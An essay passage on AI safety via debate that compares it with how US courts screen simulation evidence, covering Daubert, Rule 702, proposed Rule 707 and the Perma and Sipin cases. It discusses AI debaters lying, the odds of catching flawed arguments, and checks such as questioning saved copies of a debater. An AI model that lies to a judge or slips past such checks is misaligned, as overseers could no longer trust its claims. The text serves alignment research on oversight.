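where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts, and d is the number of times the debaters split a claim into smaller ones. A claim that needs all of its 20 parts to be true has a ρ of 20. After two rounds of splitting, the chance is one in 400, and it would take about 920 debates to have a 90% chance of catching the error. AI debaters could perhaps hold that many, but a human judge could not listen to them.

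### What courts ask before a jury sees a simulation

In US courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert, and the jury decides how much of the testimony to believe. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court gave federal judges a flexible list of questions about an expert's method. They can ask whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A judge can ask these questions about a traffic simulation program without knowing how to write one.

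Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An amendment in December 2023 spelled out this burden because some courts had been leaving such doubts to the jury. Rule 901(b)(9) deals with the more basic question of whether an item is what the side offering it says it is. For the output of a process or system, that side can present evidence that describes the process and shows that it produces an accurate result. This is easier to satisfy than Rule 702 because the side needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the point.

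A party might also offer a program's output without an expert witness, much as an AI critic might show a judge a simulation. Proposed Rule 707 would require such machine-generated evidence to meet Rule 702's reliability standard, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal courts' rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

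In *Perma Research v. Singer* (1976), a court admitted simulation evidence about something close to an untried plan. Perma had assigned Singer the rights to an anti-skid device for car brakes, and claimed that Singer had wrongly given up on it. Singer said that nobody could have made the device work properly. Perma's experts, relying partly on a computer simulation, testified that it could be perfected. The appeals court upheld the decision to let them testify, because Singer hadn't shown that it lacked an adequate basis for cross-examining them. The court added that the lawyers would have done better to exchange the underlying data and theory before the trial. A dissenting judge refused to treat a computer's output as "the equivalent of Holy Writ".

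The Washington Court of Appeals went the other way in *State v. Sipin* (2005). One of two men in a car had died in a crash, and the prosecution had to prove that the survivor had been driving. Its expert used a program called PC-CRASH to simulate how the men's bodies had moved. The court applied Washington's test, which asks whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. It found no such acceptance of PC-CRASH for predicting how people move inside a car through several impacts, ruled that the jury should not have seen the simulation, and overturned the conviction. The judges had to notice that acceptance of the program for simulating vehicles didn't make it reliable for simulating passengers, but they didn't have to work out where the bodies would have gone. A judge could use the same grounds to reject an evacuation simulation that relies on a model of rush-hour traffic.

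### Where the comparison with courts fails

Most simulations in court reconstruct past events. After a crash there are skid marks, a wreck and perhaps a witness, so an expert can check the simulation against the event in dispute. A critic of an untried plan has no such event to check against. *Perma* is closer to this situation, but even there engineers could build and test the parts of a brake.

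Courts can also pressure experts in ways that have no clear equivalent for an AI. They can order a party to hand over its program, and an expert who lies under oath risks prosecution and the loss of a career. An AI debater may lose reward in training when its opponent exposes a lie, but this deters lying only if it happens often enough. But AI debate allows a form of cross-examination that courts lack. Barnes and Christiano suggest saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and questioning the copy later, without telling it how the debate has gone since. A critic that kept changing its account of the simulated police would soon contradict its own copy.

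Two AI debaters may be the same model with different instructions, as in most of the experiments above, whereas rival experts in court usually have different training and employers. If that model has never learned that many residents leave before an evacuation order, the critic's simulator will omit these early departures and the planner won't object.

Courts also don't provide a success rate for developers to aim at, because they seldom learn afterwards whether a jury believed the right simulation. Their long experience shows which questions lawyers find useful, but not how often the answers lead to the truth. Professional judges are prone to the problems in the debate experiments too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites findings that they are influenced by the first figure they hear and make mistakes with statistics.

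Debate experiments could easily copy the division of work between judge and jury. Most use one judge who sees everything, and a judge who has watched 60,000 people get stranded in a simulation may find it hard to consider calmly whether the simulator should be admitted as evidence. A separate judge could decide whether the simulator suits the question before either debater reveals whether the plan failed in it.
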